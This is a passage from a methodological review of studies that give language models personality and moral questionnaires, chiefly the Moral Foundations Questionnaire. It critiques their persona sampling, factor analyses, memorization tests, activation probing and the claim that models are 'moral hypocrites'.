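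A much larger sample exists for the MFQ-2. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) defined ten cultural variables, such as religiosity, national pride and child-rearing values, and had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B write a persona for each of the 93,312 combinations of their values. A language model then answered the questionnaire as each persona, and the researchers averaged the answers to the six items for each foundation.

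Using every combination of the ten variables once makes them uncorrelated, whereas in any real population they are correlated. Suppose that, in people, religiosity and valuing obedient children correlate at .5, purity scores correlate at .6 with religiosity, and authority scores correlate at .6 with valuing obedience. Purity and authority would then correlate at .6 × .5 × .6 = .18 through this route alone. In the complete grid, religiosity and valuing obedience are uncorrelated, so this route adds nothing to the correlation between purity and authority, however well the model plays each persona. Before factoring such data, a researcher should weight each persona by how common its combination is in a real survey. Greco and colleagues built their variables from the World Values Survey, which could supply the weights.

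Münker generated 50 MFQ-2 samples for each combination of model and culture. The cultures are the personas, so the number of cultures limits how many factors could appear.

The clearest negative result comes from personality research. Sühr and colleagues had their 100 personas answer the Big Five Inventory-2, which measures five traits with 60 items. In human data, principal component analysis groups each trait's items on a separate component. None of the three language models' responses showed this pattern. The confirmatory analysis did not support the five-trait structure either. The table shows its results for the runs in which each persona answered all items in one conversation.

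| | Average alpha | CFI, five traits | RMSEA, five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .94 | .32 | .39 |
| GPT-3.5 | .72 | .36 | .10 |
| GPT-4 | .92 | .58 | .12 |
| People | .87 | .71 | .07 |

Llama 2 would have ranked above people on alpha alone, although its answers fit the five-trait model worst. Reporting only alpha could be similarly misleading in any MFQ study.

GPT-4's failure was more specific. When Sühr and colleagues fitted a separate one-factor model to each trait, the models fit GPT-4's answers about as well as people's, with an average CFI of .78 compared with .79. GPT-4's fit was worse than the human fit when the analysis included all five traits at once, so the problem probably lay in how items from different traits were related. A study that tested care items alone and then purity items alone would miss this kind of failure.

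The gap between GPT-4 and people may be smaller than it appears in the table. The human CFI and RMSEA come from a different questionnaire with 50 items. Chi-square also tends to be too high with only 100 respondents for 60 items, which makes even a correct factor model appear to fit worse. The personas may also have been poorly suited to the test, since GPT-4 can infer little about how anxious someone is from a few facts about their job and hobbies.

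Other studies with personas had better results. Wang (2025), in *Exploring the Psychometric Validity of AI-Generated Student Responses*, generated 2,000 student personas with GPT-4o and had each complete the Academic Motivation Scale. Exploratory and confirmatory analyses reproduced the scale's structure. Chulvi, Ángel Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond words*, gave GPT-4o personas an established scale of psychological needs and values and a new one that could not have been in the model's training data. GPT-4o answered both consistently, and the researchers concluded that it has implicit theories about how different kinds of people would respond.

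Several differences could explain why Wang found the expected structure and Sühr and colleagues did not. Wang used GPT-4o, a later model than the GPT-4 version Sühr and colleagues tested, and a sample 20 times larger. A description of a student is more relevant to academic motivation than a list of hobbies is to personality. The wording of the items could also have led the model to answer related items similarly. Wang's result shows that a persona sample can reproduce an expected factor structure, but it is weaker evidence about the MFQ, whose five factors are not clearly separated even in people.

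### Why a cleaner structure is also a mismatch

If GPT-4o has learned a pattern in how people answer questionnaires, its personas may follow that pattern more closely than people do. Barrie and Cerina (2026) found this closer fit for social attitudes in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*. They gave 28 language models personas with demographic traits and compared the models' answers to 52 items with those in the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans.

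They mainly measured constraint, which is how well a person's attitude on one subject predicts their attitudes on others. They used the first principal component's share of the variance and an index based on the determinant of the correlation matrix. The determinant is 1 if all items are uncorrelated and falls toward 0 as items become more predictable from each other. For two items it is 1 − r², so a correlation of .3 gives .91 and a correlation of .9 gives .19.

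Constraint was substantially higher in the language models than in people. When Barrie and Cerina accounted for the personas' demographic traits, constraint fell far more in the models than in people, so the models' answers were related largely because they followed from the same few traits. The models also overweighted the leading dimension and lacked some of the weaker dimensions found in people.

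Those weaker dimensions matter most for the MFQ, because without them only the two broad groups of foundations, individualizing and binding, remain. If a language model's answers exaggerate the contrast between these groups and lose the other distinctions, they could fit a two-factor model very well and show no evidence of five separate foundations.

Exaggerated correlations lead to wrong predictions about people. Care and authority correlate at +.18 among Norwegians, so if scores follow a normal distribution, about 28% of people are above average on both. If a model associates care with liberals and authority with conservatives, its personas' scores might correlate at −.5, and only 17% of them would be above average on both. The model would then underestimate the share of people who score above average on both by more than a third, even if it had every foundation's average and spread exactly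 right.

People sometimes misread questions or answer carelessly. These random errors lower the correlations among their answers, so somewhat higher loadings in a language model are no cause for concern. But a lack of such errors would not explain a cleaner separation between foundations, because correcting for error does not make the human foundations more distinct. In the Norwegian sample, it makes neighboring foundations almost indistinguishable. If a model's answers formed five sharply separate factors, they would be further from people's corrected answers than from the raw ones.

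Lin describes the opposite distortion, a "factorial collapse", in which training that rewards agreeable answers pushes a model toward endorsing everything socially desirable. The answers then vary little, the items correlate strongly, one general factor replaces the separate traits, and alpha again rises. A high alpha, a high CFI for a one-factor model and a dominant first component are therefore all reasons to compare the full correlation matrix with the human one, to see whether the items correlate more strongly than they do in people's answers.

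Barrie and Cerina's adjustment for demographic traits would also be useful in an MFQ study. Among people with the same age, religion and politics, answers to different items are still correlated. To test whether a model captures this, a researcher can remove the effect of the listed traits from the human and model data and compare the remaining correlations. The model has to answer all the items in one conversation, because separate conversations would leave no such correlations to compare.

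## Ruling out structure that comes from item wording or memory

If a language model answers the MFQ-30 as several hundred personas and the answers form five factors, the model may weigh five moral concerns separately. It may also have given similar answers to items with similar wording, or to items it recognized as ones psychologists score together. All three explanations predict high loadings, high alphas and good fit, so other tests are needed to tell them apart.

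### Value dimensions without respondents

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings to analyze a questionnaire without collecting any answers. The questionnaire is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, whose 57 items measure 19 values, such as hedonism and societal security, with three items each. The paper replaces people's ratings of each item with the item's embedding, so each number in the list takes the place of one person's rating.

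Raw embeddings of questionnaire items almost never correlate negatively, because the items have such similar grammar and style. The researchers therefore subtracted the average embedding of all 57 items from each one. This makes some correlations negative automatically, because deviations from an average sum to zero. Even 57 unrelated items would correlate at about −1/56, or −.02. The presence of negative correlations is therefore less informative than which items correlate negatively and how strongly.

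The pattern was close to the one in human data from 49 countries. Cronbach's alpha averaged .77 across the 19 values, compared with .70 in people and −.05 for random numbers. The 171 correlations between pairs of values correlated at .74 with the human ones, explaining 55% of their variance. These figures come from the best of five embedding models. The other four had average alphas of .57 to .67, so only the best model reached the human average, but all five were far above the result for random numbers.

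Pellert and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Cutler and Condon put personality adjectives into a sentence template and ran a principal component analysis on the resulting embeddings. The analysis adequately recovered three of the five factors known from human ratings.

An embedding yields scales that pass the usual reliability check, even though it has no values that could differ from one respondent to the next. The structure in a language model's answers could likewise come from similarity of meaning between items. Good scales rely on this similarity, and people also answer two items about cruelty alike partly because both are about cruelty. But meaning alone can produce much of the expected structure, so finding that structure is weak evidence of anything beyond similar meaning.

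The 55% figure may not carry over to the MFQ, which Pellert and colleagues did not analyze. The method would also need to change, because the MFQ-30's relevance items all begin with "Whether or not", so their embeddings would probably group together regardless of foundation. Subtracting separate averages for the relevance and agreement items would remove this difference between the two sets, but subtracting one average for all 30 items would not.

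### Items that bear on several foundations

The published scoring key assigns each item to one foundation, but an item may relate to several. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, developed a method for labeling a text with every foundation it bears on, using language models, and applied it to the MFQ to look for items that may load on more than one. The model judges all five foundations in a single prompt, which worked much better on Reddit comments than asking about each foundation separately. The F1 score (which combines missed labels and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) rose from .21 to .43 for authority and from .14 to .38 for purity.

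Those scores are still low, so a flag from the classifier is only a reason to ask human readers about an item. Chen and colleagues also attribute the improvement to the model's use of relations among the labels, so its prediction about authority in a text affects its prediction about loyalty. That helps with Reddit comments, but it could make two foundations seem to overlap in an item because they usually overlap elsewhere.

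Zakharin and Bates found that in people's answers, the authority item about a soldier groups with loyalty items, and the one about the roles of men and women groups with purity items. These two items can help test whether a language model's answers reflect memorization of the published key. If the model answers them in line with the other authority items, its answers match the key more closely than people's do. If its answers group them as people's do, memorization of the key doesn't explain the grouping, although the meaning of the items still could.

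A broader test uses all 435 pairs of items. For each pair, the researcher records the correlation in the model's answers, the correlation in people's answers and the similarity of the two embeddings. Suppose the model's correlations match the human ones at r = .70, while embedding similarity correlates at .80 with the model's and .70 with the human ones. The agreement that remains after accounting for wording is the partial correlation:

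(.70 − .80 × .70) / √[(1 − .80²)(1 − .70²)] = .33

Less than half of the original correlation is left. Each item appears in 29 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and ordinary significance tests do not apply. The researcher can instead shuffle the item names in one table many times and count how often the result is at least as high as the observed value.

The adjustment can remove some of the shared meaning that makes a scale valid, and it can leave in similarities that affect the answering model but that the embedding model does not capture. A better solution is to write items that separate wording from foundation. With five foundations and six settings, such as a school, a hospital and a sports team, a researcher can write 30 items, one for each combination. Of the 435 pairs of items, 75 share a foundation and 60 share a setting. If the pairs that share a setting correlate as strongly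 as those that share a foundation, surface similarity is shaping the answers.

### What models know about the MFQ

Language models have probably read the MFQ during training, along with papers that explain its scoring. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested what 21 models knew about four questionnaires, including the MFQ-30 with its two attention checks. They took five measurements, repeating each three times:

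- For recall, they gave the model the questionnaire's name and an item number and asked for the exact text. They scored the answer by its embedding similarity to the real item, leaving out refusals.
- For keywords, they hid the most informative word in each item and counted how often the model supplied it.
- For foundations, they showed the model an item and the list of foundations and asked which one the item measures.
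- For option scores, they asked how many points each answer option is worth. The error is the average distance from the correct number.
- For target scores, they asked the model to pick the option that would produce a given score, and again measured the average distance.

| Measure on the MFQ | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 405B | Comparison value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
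| Recall, similarity | .17 | .31 | .95 | .05 | .30 |
| Keywords, share correct | .35 | .81 | .46 | .35 | .25 |
| Foundations, F1 | .95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .94 | .20 |
| Option scores, error | .70 | .03 | .66 | 2.39 | 1.94 |
| Target scores, error | .68 | .39 | .41 | .93 | 2.17 |

The comparison values for the last three measures are what random guessing would give. For recall, the comparison value is the similarity between an item and a general description of its foundation. For keywords, it is the 10th percentile of the 21 models' scores, because nobody knows how a model that had never seen the MFQ would score.

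Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.9% of the recall requests. With 32 items and three repeats, its recall score of .95 is therefore based on only three answers, possibly to the same item each time. Among models that gave more than a handful of answers, only GPT-4.1 (.32) and GPT-5 (.31) scored above .30. Han and colleagues therefore have little evidence that these models can recite the MFQ, but the low scores aren't good evidence that they can't, because a model that knew every item but not the numbering would also score low. Comparing each answer with the closest item in the questionnaire would fix this.

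GPT-5's keyword score of .81 is the best sign that a model remembers the wording. Some hidden words are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, but none of the other 20 models scored above .52 on the same sentences. Hiding words in newly written items would show how much of GPT-5's lead comes from memory and how much from better guessing.

The near-perfect scores for assigning items to foundations are weaker evidence of memorization than they seem, because a reader who had never heard of the MFQ could match a statement about compassion with care. Llama 3.1 405B did worse than guessing on the option scores but still assigned items with an F1 of .94, so a model can assign items well without knowing the scoring rules. The option scores are also a flawed test of memory, because the prompt asked for positive integers and the published scale starts at 0. A model that remembered the published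 numbers had to either change them or break the instruction.

A model that can hit a target score when asked may not do so unprompted. This ability matters most in persona samples. If a model assigns a persona one level of agreement for purity, gives it to every item it classifies as a purity item, and does the same for the other foundations, five clean factors will appear. The risk is greatest when the persona description names the foundations, so researchers should describe people by their lives and beliefs instead.

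The models recalled the MFQ less well than the personality and values questionnaires, which had average recall scores of .36 and .37. But larger models generally recalled more than smaller ones from the same family, and all 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, so anyone using a 2026 model should repeat the measurements.

### Rephrased items, new items and shuffled labels

Rephrasing the items makes it harder for a model to reproduce answers from training that accompanied the exact wording. If the same factors still appear, they did not come from verbatim memory. But a good paraphrase keeps the meaning, so the model can still classify a purity item as one, and the item embeddings will hardly change. If the factors disappear, the result is also ambiguous, because models often change their answers when an item is reworded, whether or not they had memorized the original.

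New items are a stronger check, since no model can have memorized them. They need their own human data, however, because how well a factor model fits people's answers to the old items doesn't show how well it would fit their answers to the new ones. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to expand the Moral Foundations Vignettes to about 200 scenes per foundation, which experts then reviewed. Next, 39 people, mostly doctoral students, rated a mixture of old and new scenes for wrongness from 1 to 5. The original scenes averaged 3.45 and the new ones 3.31, close enough to pass an equivalence test that allowed a gap of up to 0.30.

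Showing that the new scenes are equally wrong does not show that ordinary readers see them as violating the intended foundation, which Clifford and colleagues had checked for the original vignettes. Model-written items can also reintroduce structure that comes from wording. In the examples Yu and colleagues print for emotional harm, people laugh, smirk or mutter at strangers, often on a train or bus. The instructions for these scenes excluded authority roles and group conflict, which makes care easier to distinguish from authority and loyalty than it often is in real life. New items also do not stop a model from applying its knowledge of the theory to any statement about disgust or obedience.

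Shuffling the labels on the answer options keeps a model from relying on numbers that appeared next to items in its training data. For example, "strongly agree" might be option C for one item and option F for the next. The model can still reproduce a memorized verbal answer or infer which answer suits the persona.

Researchers can also shuffle the foundation labels in the analysis. They randomly assign the 30 items to five groups of six, each with three relevance and three agreement items, fit the five-factor model, and repeat this a few thousand times. If the published key does not fit better than nearly all of the random ones, its good fit came from something all the items share, such as a general tendency to agree. If it does, the grouping is real, but similar wording or a memorized key would produce the same result.

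### Looking for foundations inside the model

Two studies from 2026 begin by examining a model's internal activations rather than its answers to the questionnaire. As a model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To probe a layer, a researcher collects the activations for sentences with and without some property and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations, and its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If the classifier works on sentences it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the property.

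Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six such probes, the sixth for liberty, on three of Ai2's OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each probe learned to distinguish 32 sentences about one foundation from 32 neutral sentences on matching topics. All six reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer of the smallest model, but each test set had only 16 sentences.

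This accuracy shows that the model registers moral content, but not that it distinguishes the foundations, because no probe had to separate care from loyalty, for example. The evidence that it does distinguish them is that the six probe directions had an average cosine similarity of only .26 in one of the middle layers, where 1 means that all six point the same way and 0 that they have nothing in common. For six probes on unrelated properties, such as tense and topic, the average was .013. The foundations thus have separate directions with a shared part, which may be moral or merely emotional. Reblitz-Richardson did not run the comparison that would show which it is.

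The wording problem also affects these directions, so a direction labeled "care" reflects the texts used to compute it as well as the concept. Reblitz-Richardson computed a second set of directions for the 7-billion-parameter model from 30 of the original vignettes. For the same foundation, the directions from the two sets of texts had a similarity of only .07 to .21. Within the vignettes, directions for different foundations had an average similarity of .42 to .62, depending on the layer. A care direction from the vignettes was therefore typically more similar to the vignettes' loyalty direction than to the care direction from the other sentences. There were only five vignettes per foundation, and all of them shared the same neutral comparison texts, which probably exaggerates the contrast.

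Yu and colleagues ran a harder version of this test on 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Half were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and half were tuned to follow instructions. For each foundation, they took the average activations for scenes that violate it and subtracted the average for scenes that break a harmless social convention. They then checked whether the resulting direction picked out Reddit posts that people had labeled with that foundation.

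It did so in every base model for every foundation, but not by much. The usual measure is the chance that a random post about the foundation scores higher than a random comparison post, where guessing would give .50. For the typical base model, it was .61 for authority, the clearest foundation, and .56 for loyalty, the weakest. These figures are somewhat too high because the researchers picked the layer that best separated these same posts. Their description of the foundations as highly separable is too strong for this evidence.

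Neither study found the division into individualizing and binding foundations. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14 models, much as they are in Norwegians' answers. But fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and purity stood apart from the rest in 12. Reblitz-Richardson most often found care paired with purity. That study's test for the two groups could not have reached significance, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, which makes the smallest possible p-value .10. When Reblitz-Richardson used an algorithm to group the moral sentences by their activations, without the foundation labels, the groups barely matched the foundations (.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match).

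### Distinct concepts and separate dispositions

A historian of religion can tell a violation of purity from an act of disloyalty without being troubled by either. In the same way, a model can represent five moral concerns as distinct concepts without having five separate dispositions, meaning stable tendencies to give each concern a certain weight. A simple model of a moral judgment shows the difference:

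wrongness = w₁ × harm + w₂ × disloyalty

Here harm and disloyalty are the amounts of each that the language model detects in a scene, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights it gives them. Probing tests whether the model records the two amounts separately. The MFQ items are about the weights, and factor analysis examines how the weights vary together across respondents.

Suppose a model plays three personas and gives harm and disloyalty equal weight in each, with both weights at 1 for the first persona, 2 for the second, and 3 for the third. The personas' answers would show a single factor because the two weights rise and fall together, even if the model distinguishes harm from disloyalty perfectly in every scene. The angle between two directions therefore does not determine the correlation between two foundation scores. A cosine of .26 between the care and loyalty directions would be compatible with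 any correlation, including a negative one.

The results from base models support the same conclusion. These models learn to continue text by all kinds of writers, from preachers to satirists, and telling those writers' concerns apart makes their text easier to predict. Training would therefore encourage a model to represent the foundations whether or not it favors any of them. Some of what Yu and colleagues found looks more like knowledge of a topic than like moral concern. When they broke the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into narrower features, those classed under authority included one for company hierarchies and another for job titles such as "assistant professor".

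Steering provides the best evidence that these directions are more than stored knowledge. Yu and colleagues added each foundation's direction to the models' activations, or subtracted it, at up to 20% of the activations' usual size while the models answered the MFQ-2. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the matching foundation's score rose almost linearly as more of the direction was added and fell almost linearly as more was subtracted. Steering hardly reduced general ability, as accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

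The steering result shows that the direction can influence the answers, but a disposition also has to be specific to its foundation and present without steering. For each combination, the researchers chose the layer where steering raised the score most steeply, among layers with a nearly linear response, and they report the effect only on the matching foundation. Steering toward loyalty would therefore count as a success even if it also raised authority and purity, as it did when Andersen and Dichas steered Gemma 4. Reporting the effect of every direction on every foundation would show whether each direction is specific to its own.

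A disposition should also affect answers outside the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Yu and colleagues steered the models from authority toward care, then gave them a values questionnaire and a question about political views. The six value scores they examined moved in the predicted direction in 76% of cases, but political views moved as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question is a noisy measure and that training discourages models from taking political positions. Either explanation could be right, but the link to political views remains unsupported in most of the models.

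To test whether a model's answers depend on these directions, researchers could first record how strongly each direction is active while the model answers as different personas. If the purity direction's activity varies with the persona and predicts answers to newly written purity items better than it predicts answers about loyalty, the model is using something specific to purity. Researchers could then remove the direction and check whether the personas differ less on purity but still differ on the other foundations. Removing a random direction of the same size would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all. Reblitz-Richardson removed and added foundation directions in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model without this comparison, and therefore treats the effects as preliminary.

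## Comparing relevance ratings with judgments of concrete cases

If a model's purity score reflects a stable tendency to care about purity, the score should predict how the model judges cases outside the questionnaire. Researchers can test this by giving the model the MFQ, having it rate how wrong the act is in each of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, and checking whether higher scores on a foundation go with harsher ratings of its violations. In people, the two are moderately related. The main study of language models found almost no relationship and called the models hypocrites, but its data support a much weaker conclusion.

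### How closely people's answers agree

Clifford and colleagues gave both instruments to the same Americans. For each kind of vignette, they used the five questionnaire scores to predict a person's average wrongness rating:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × care + b₂ × fairness + b₃ × loyalty + b₄ × authority + b₅ × purity + error

Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) obtained the original data to compare with language models, and they report the results in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* The questionnaire scores explained between 17% and 38% of the variance in the ratings, depending on the foundation. The score for the matching foundation was always a significant predictor.

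The square root of R² is the correlation between the actual and predicted ratings, which here ranges from .41 to .62. One questionnaire score cannot predict better than the best combination of all five, so the correlation between people's loyalty scores and their ratings of disloyal acts, for example, is at most .62. Random error is part of the reason these correlations are below 1. Cronbach's alpha averaged .74 for the questionnaire and .87 for the vignettes, so even if two traits were perfectly correlated, their measured scores would correlate at only about √(.74 × .87) = .80.

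### Why the order of the foundations can mislead

A simpler check would be whether a model ranks the foundations in the same order on both instruments, but the average person would fail it. Moderate Americans score lowest on purity on the MFQ, yet Clifford and colleagues' respondents rated the purity scenes as the most wrong. The scenes differ in severity as well as in foundation. In one purity scene, a morgue employee eats pizza off a dead body, while in one loyalty scene, an American ambassador jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are.

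The table compares a made-up model with these human averages. The questionnaire scores are means on a scale from 0 to 5, and the vignette ratings are on a scale from 0 to 4.

| | Questionnaire, people | Questionnaire, model | Vignettes, people | Vignettes, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Purity | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The model scores higher on loyalty than on purity in the questionnaire, but it rates the purity vignettes as worse than the loyalty ones. Compared with the human averages, however, it is 0.3 points higher on loyalty and 0.7 higher on purity in the questionnaire, and 0.2 and 0.6 points higher in the vignettes. On both instruments, the model is slightly more concerned than people about loyalty and much more concerned about purity. Researchers should therefore subtract the human average from each score before comparing profiles, and preferably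 also divide by the human standard deviation, because the scales differ.

### How Nunes and colleagues ran the test

Nunes and colleagues tested four models from 2023: GPT-4 (version 0613), Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70B. In the system prompt, they told each model that it was an artificial intelligence that reacts to vignettes on psychological scales, and asked for a list of numbers without explanations. Within one chat, the model answered both halves of the MFQ-30 and rated 68 vignettes that earlier researchers had validated in the United States and Brazil. The vignettes cover the five foundations and liberty, with separate sets for emotional and physical harm.

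Each model went through this 100 times with the questionnaire first and 100 times with the vignettes first, and the researchers shuffled the items every time. After informal trials, they set the temperature to 1.2 for GPT-4, 0.85 for Claude and 0.95 for the other two. A valid run needed exactly 16 answers to each half of the questionnaire (15 scored items and a check item) and 68 vignette ratings, all within the scale. It also had to pass the two attention checks.

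Only GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 produced enough valid runs:

- Llama 2 tended to repeat the items along with its answers, which exceeded its token limit.
- Gemini Pro produced three valid runs out of 200. It usually returned the wrong number of answers, in 166 runs for the vignettes and in 129 for the second half of the questionnaire.
- Claude 2.1 produced 158 valid runs, 99 with the questionnaire first and 59 with the vignettes first.
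- GPT-4 produced either 189 valid runs, according to a table in the paper, or 182, according to the text. The adjusted R² values in the regressions match 182. The seven missing runs are probably the ones that failed an attention check by giving 0 or 1 to the statement that it is better to do good than to do bad.

These failures probably reflect the long lists and strict format more than the models' moral views. A shorter set of vignettes might have produced more usable runs. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* reports a survey with 21 vignettes, three for each of the same seven categories. Its three emotional harm vignettes had an alpha of .88, so a short set can still be reliable in people.

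### Agreement within each instrument

Nunes and colleagues first asked whether each model was consistent within an instrument, using Cronbach's alpha averaged over the foundations.

| | Questionnaire | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| People | .74 | .87 |
| GPT-4 | .81 | .72 |
| Claude 2.1 | .46 | .91 |

They concluded that both models were about as consistent as people. That is fair for GPT-4, but Claude's alpha on the questionnaire was well below the usual minimum of .70. GPT-4's alpha was higher when the questionnaire came first.

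Nunes and colleagues explain Claude's low alpha in an earlier version of the paper. Claude answered each of the 30 items the same way in every valid run when the questionnaire came first, and did so for half of them when the vignettes came first. They call this the "correct answer effect". Alpha can be low when a model's answers hardly vary, so Claude's was low even though its answers were extremely consistent from run to run.

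### Agreement between the two instruments

Nunes and colleagues compared the instruments by repeating Clifford and colleagues' regressions with model runs in place of people. For each kind of vignette, the table gives R² and the partial correlation between the ratings and the matching questionnaire score, controlling for the other four scores. The paper does not report the partial correlations, so we calculated them from its coefficients and standard errors.

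| Vignettes | GPT-4, R² | GPT-4, matching score | Claude 2.1, R² | Claude 2.1, matching score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care, emotional harm | .031 | .08 | .072 | .05 |
| Care, physical harm | .008 | .04 | .040 | .08 |
| Fairness | .028 | −.02 | .053 | −.03 |
| Loyalty | .047 | .19 | .102 | .08 |
| Authority | .045 | −.01 | .037 | .00 |
| Purity | .036 | .05 | .074 | .20 |
| Liberty | .059 | no MFQ scale | .100 | no MFQ scale |

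Every R² is far below the human range of .17 to .38. Five random predictors would explain on average 5 / (N − 1) of the variance in N runs, which is about .03 for both models, and some of the R² values are no higher than that. None of GPT-4's seven regressions is significant as a whole, while four of Claude's are (emotional harm, loyalty, purity and liberty).

Nunes and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they write that the significant predictors did not correspond to the foundation being predicted. In their table, GPT-4's loyalty score predicted its loyalty ratings, and Claude's purity score predicted its purity ratings. These two matches are still weak evidence of agreement, because 12 independent tests on unrelated data would give two or more significant results at the 5% level about 12% of the time. Claude's purity score also predicted its ratings of all six other kinds of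 vignettes, so it seems to reflect how harshly Claude rated everything, not its attitude to purity.

Nunes and colleagues reported reasonable consistency within each instrument, which is a form of reliability, but almost no agreement between the instruments, which counts against validity. Jung and colleagues summarize the study as finding reasonable validity but low reliability, so readers who know it only from later papers may have the findings backward.

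### The charge of hypocrisy

Nunes and colleagues call answers hypocritical if they endorse a value in the abstract but conflict with it in a concrete case. In their example, Alex rates unfair treatment as highly relevant to right and wrong, then sees nothing wrong with copying a classmate's exam answers or taking a shortcut in a marathon. They use "inconsistency" for conflicts at the same level of abstraction, such as between two questionnaire items.

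The researchers argue that a model is not properly aligned with a value if it endorses the value in general but fails to apply it. People who do this lose moral authority, they say, and a model that takes part in moral decisions should meet the same standard. They concede that their definition of hypocrisy is largely stipulated and that "deception" is probably the wrong word for a model's contradictory output. A reader can therefore take any contradiction seriously without calling it hypocrisy.

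The main problem is that the regressions do not test for such a contradiction. The definition concerns the level of two answers, while a regression measures whether they rise and fall together across runs. Consider three models:

- The first gives fairness the maximum score in every run and always rates cheating as extremely wrong. It is perfectly coherent, but its answers never vary, so there is no correlation to calculate.
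- The second also gives fairness the maximum score in every run, but always rates cheating as not wrong at all. It contradicts itself in every run, and again there is no correlation.
- The third scores 4 on fairness in half its runs and 5 in the rest, and it rates cheating at 0 and 1 in the same runs. Its correlation is a perfect 1, although it sees cheating as hardly wrong.

A researcher therefore cannot use a low R² to tell a coherent model from one that behaves like Alex. To find the latter, a researcher would check the average scores to see whether the model endorses fairness more strongly than people do but judges cheating more leniently. The regression tables do not show this.

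### People also agree only in part

Nunes and colleagues write that the human respondents "did not contradict themselves" and so were not hypocrites by their definition. A regression across a group cannot show that each member was consistent. The questionnaire scores left 62% to 83% of the variance in people's ratings unexplained. Even at a correlation of .62, if scores are normally distributed, about 29% of people would be above average on one instrument and below average on the other. Some of those people answered carelessly, but others probably held a general principle more strongly than they applied it.

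The comparison is still informative, because people's general and concrete answers are clearly related, while the models' are almost unrelated. A model that answers as people do should show a correlation of about .4 to .6. A correlation of .95 would also be unlike people's, and researchers should check whether the model had repeated its earlier numbers.

### Relevance is not severity

Some of the disagreement in people is reasonable, because the two instruments ask about different things. A relevance item asks how much weight a type of consideration deserves. A wrongness rating depends on that weight and on how much of the consideration is present in the scene:

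wrongness = weight × amount

Someone who gives loyalty a weight of 5 but sees very little disloyalty in the ambassador's joke will rate it mildly, while someone who gives loyalty a weight of 2 but sees the joke as a serious betrayal may rate it more harshly. Both ratings are consistent with each person's principles, because the two people disagree about how disloyal the joke is.

Loyalty raises an extra difficulty for a language model, which has no obvious country unless the prompt assigns one. One MFQ item is "I am proud of my country's history", and the ambassador scene is written for American readers. The survey with 21 vignettes changed the ambassador to a Polish one in Germany. A model may read the questionnaire item as a question about itself and the vignette as a question about Americans, so its two answers could differ for a reason unrelated to how much it values loyalty.

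The questionnaire score also combines relevance and agreement ratings. Nunes and colleagues followed the common practice of adding the two halves together, and found lower alphas for the agreement half in every group. In people, the relevance and agreement items partly form separate factors, so a study of relevance ratings should report the relevance half separately.

### What low variance can and cannot explain

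Claude gave identical questionnaire answers in 99 of its 158 valid runs. Nunes and colleagues write that their conclusions hold for each order of the instruments separately, but when Claude answered the questionnaire first, all five predictors were constant, so no regression is possible. Its pooled results come from the other 59 runs and from the difference between the two orders. In those pooled results, purity predicted all the vignette judgments, which would happen if answering the vignettes first changed both Claude's purity score and its general harshness. Adding the order as a sixth predictor would show whether this happened.

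GPT-4's answers varied more. With the questionnaire first, it gave at least two different answers to every scored item. With the vignettes first, it gave a constant answer to only five. Whether small variation weakens a correlation depends on what else varies. Suppose the human correlation is r = .5, and the model's questionnaire scores vary only u = 1/8 as much as people's, which is about what Abdurahman and colleagues found for GPT-3.5. If everything else that affects the vignette ratings varies as much as it does in people, the correlation falls to

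r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²) = .07

But if all other influences on the ratings also shrink to one-eighth, the correlation remains .5. Low variance therefore weakens the correlation only if the questionnaire scores lose proportionally more variation than those other influences. Nobody has published figures for these two losses in GPT-4.

Neither unreliable scales nor a small sample can explain GPT-4's result. With alphas of .81 and .72, a perfect correlation would still appear as .76, and 182 runs are plenty to detect an R² of .17. So whatever made GPT-4's questionnaire answers higher or lower in a given run had little effect on its judgments of the vignettes, even though the model answered both in the same chat and could see its earlier answers. One plausible cause is that early answers influence later ones within a list but hardly affect the next list, which has a different question and scale.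 A single run is therefore not like a person who brings the same values to both tasks, though GPT-4's average values could still agree across the two.

Nunes and colleagues suggest a broader explanation. Questionnaire items appear together in training data, and so do vignettes, so a model may learn which answers go with each set without mastering the concepts that connect them. Reblitz-Richardson's work on OLMo fits this explanation, since the care direction computed from vignettes was more similar to the vignettes' loyalty direction than to the care direction computed from other sentences. But the low R² in GPT-4's regressions is not evidence for mimicry over understanding, because a model that had fully mastered the concepts could also produce it if its runs differed only by chance.

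### A better comparison

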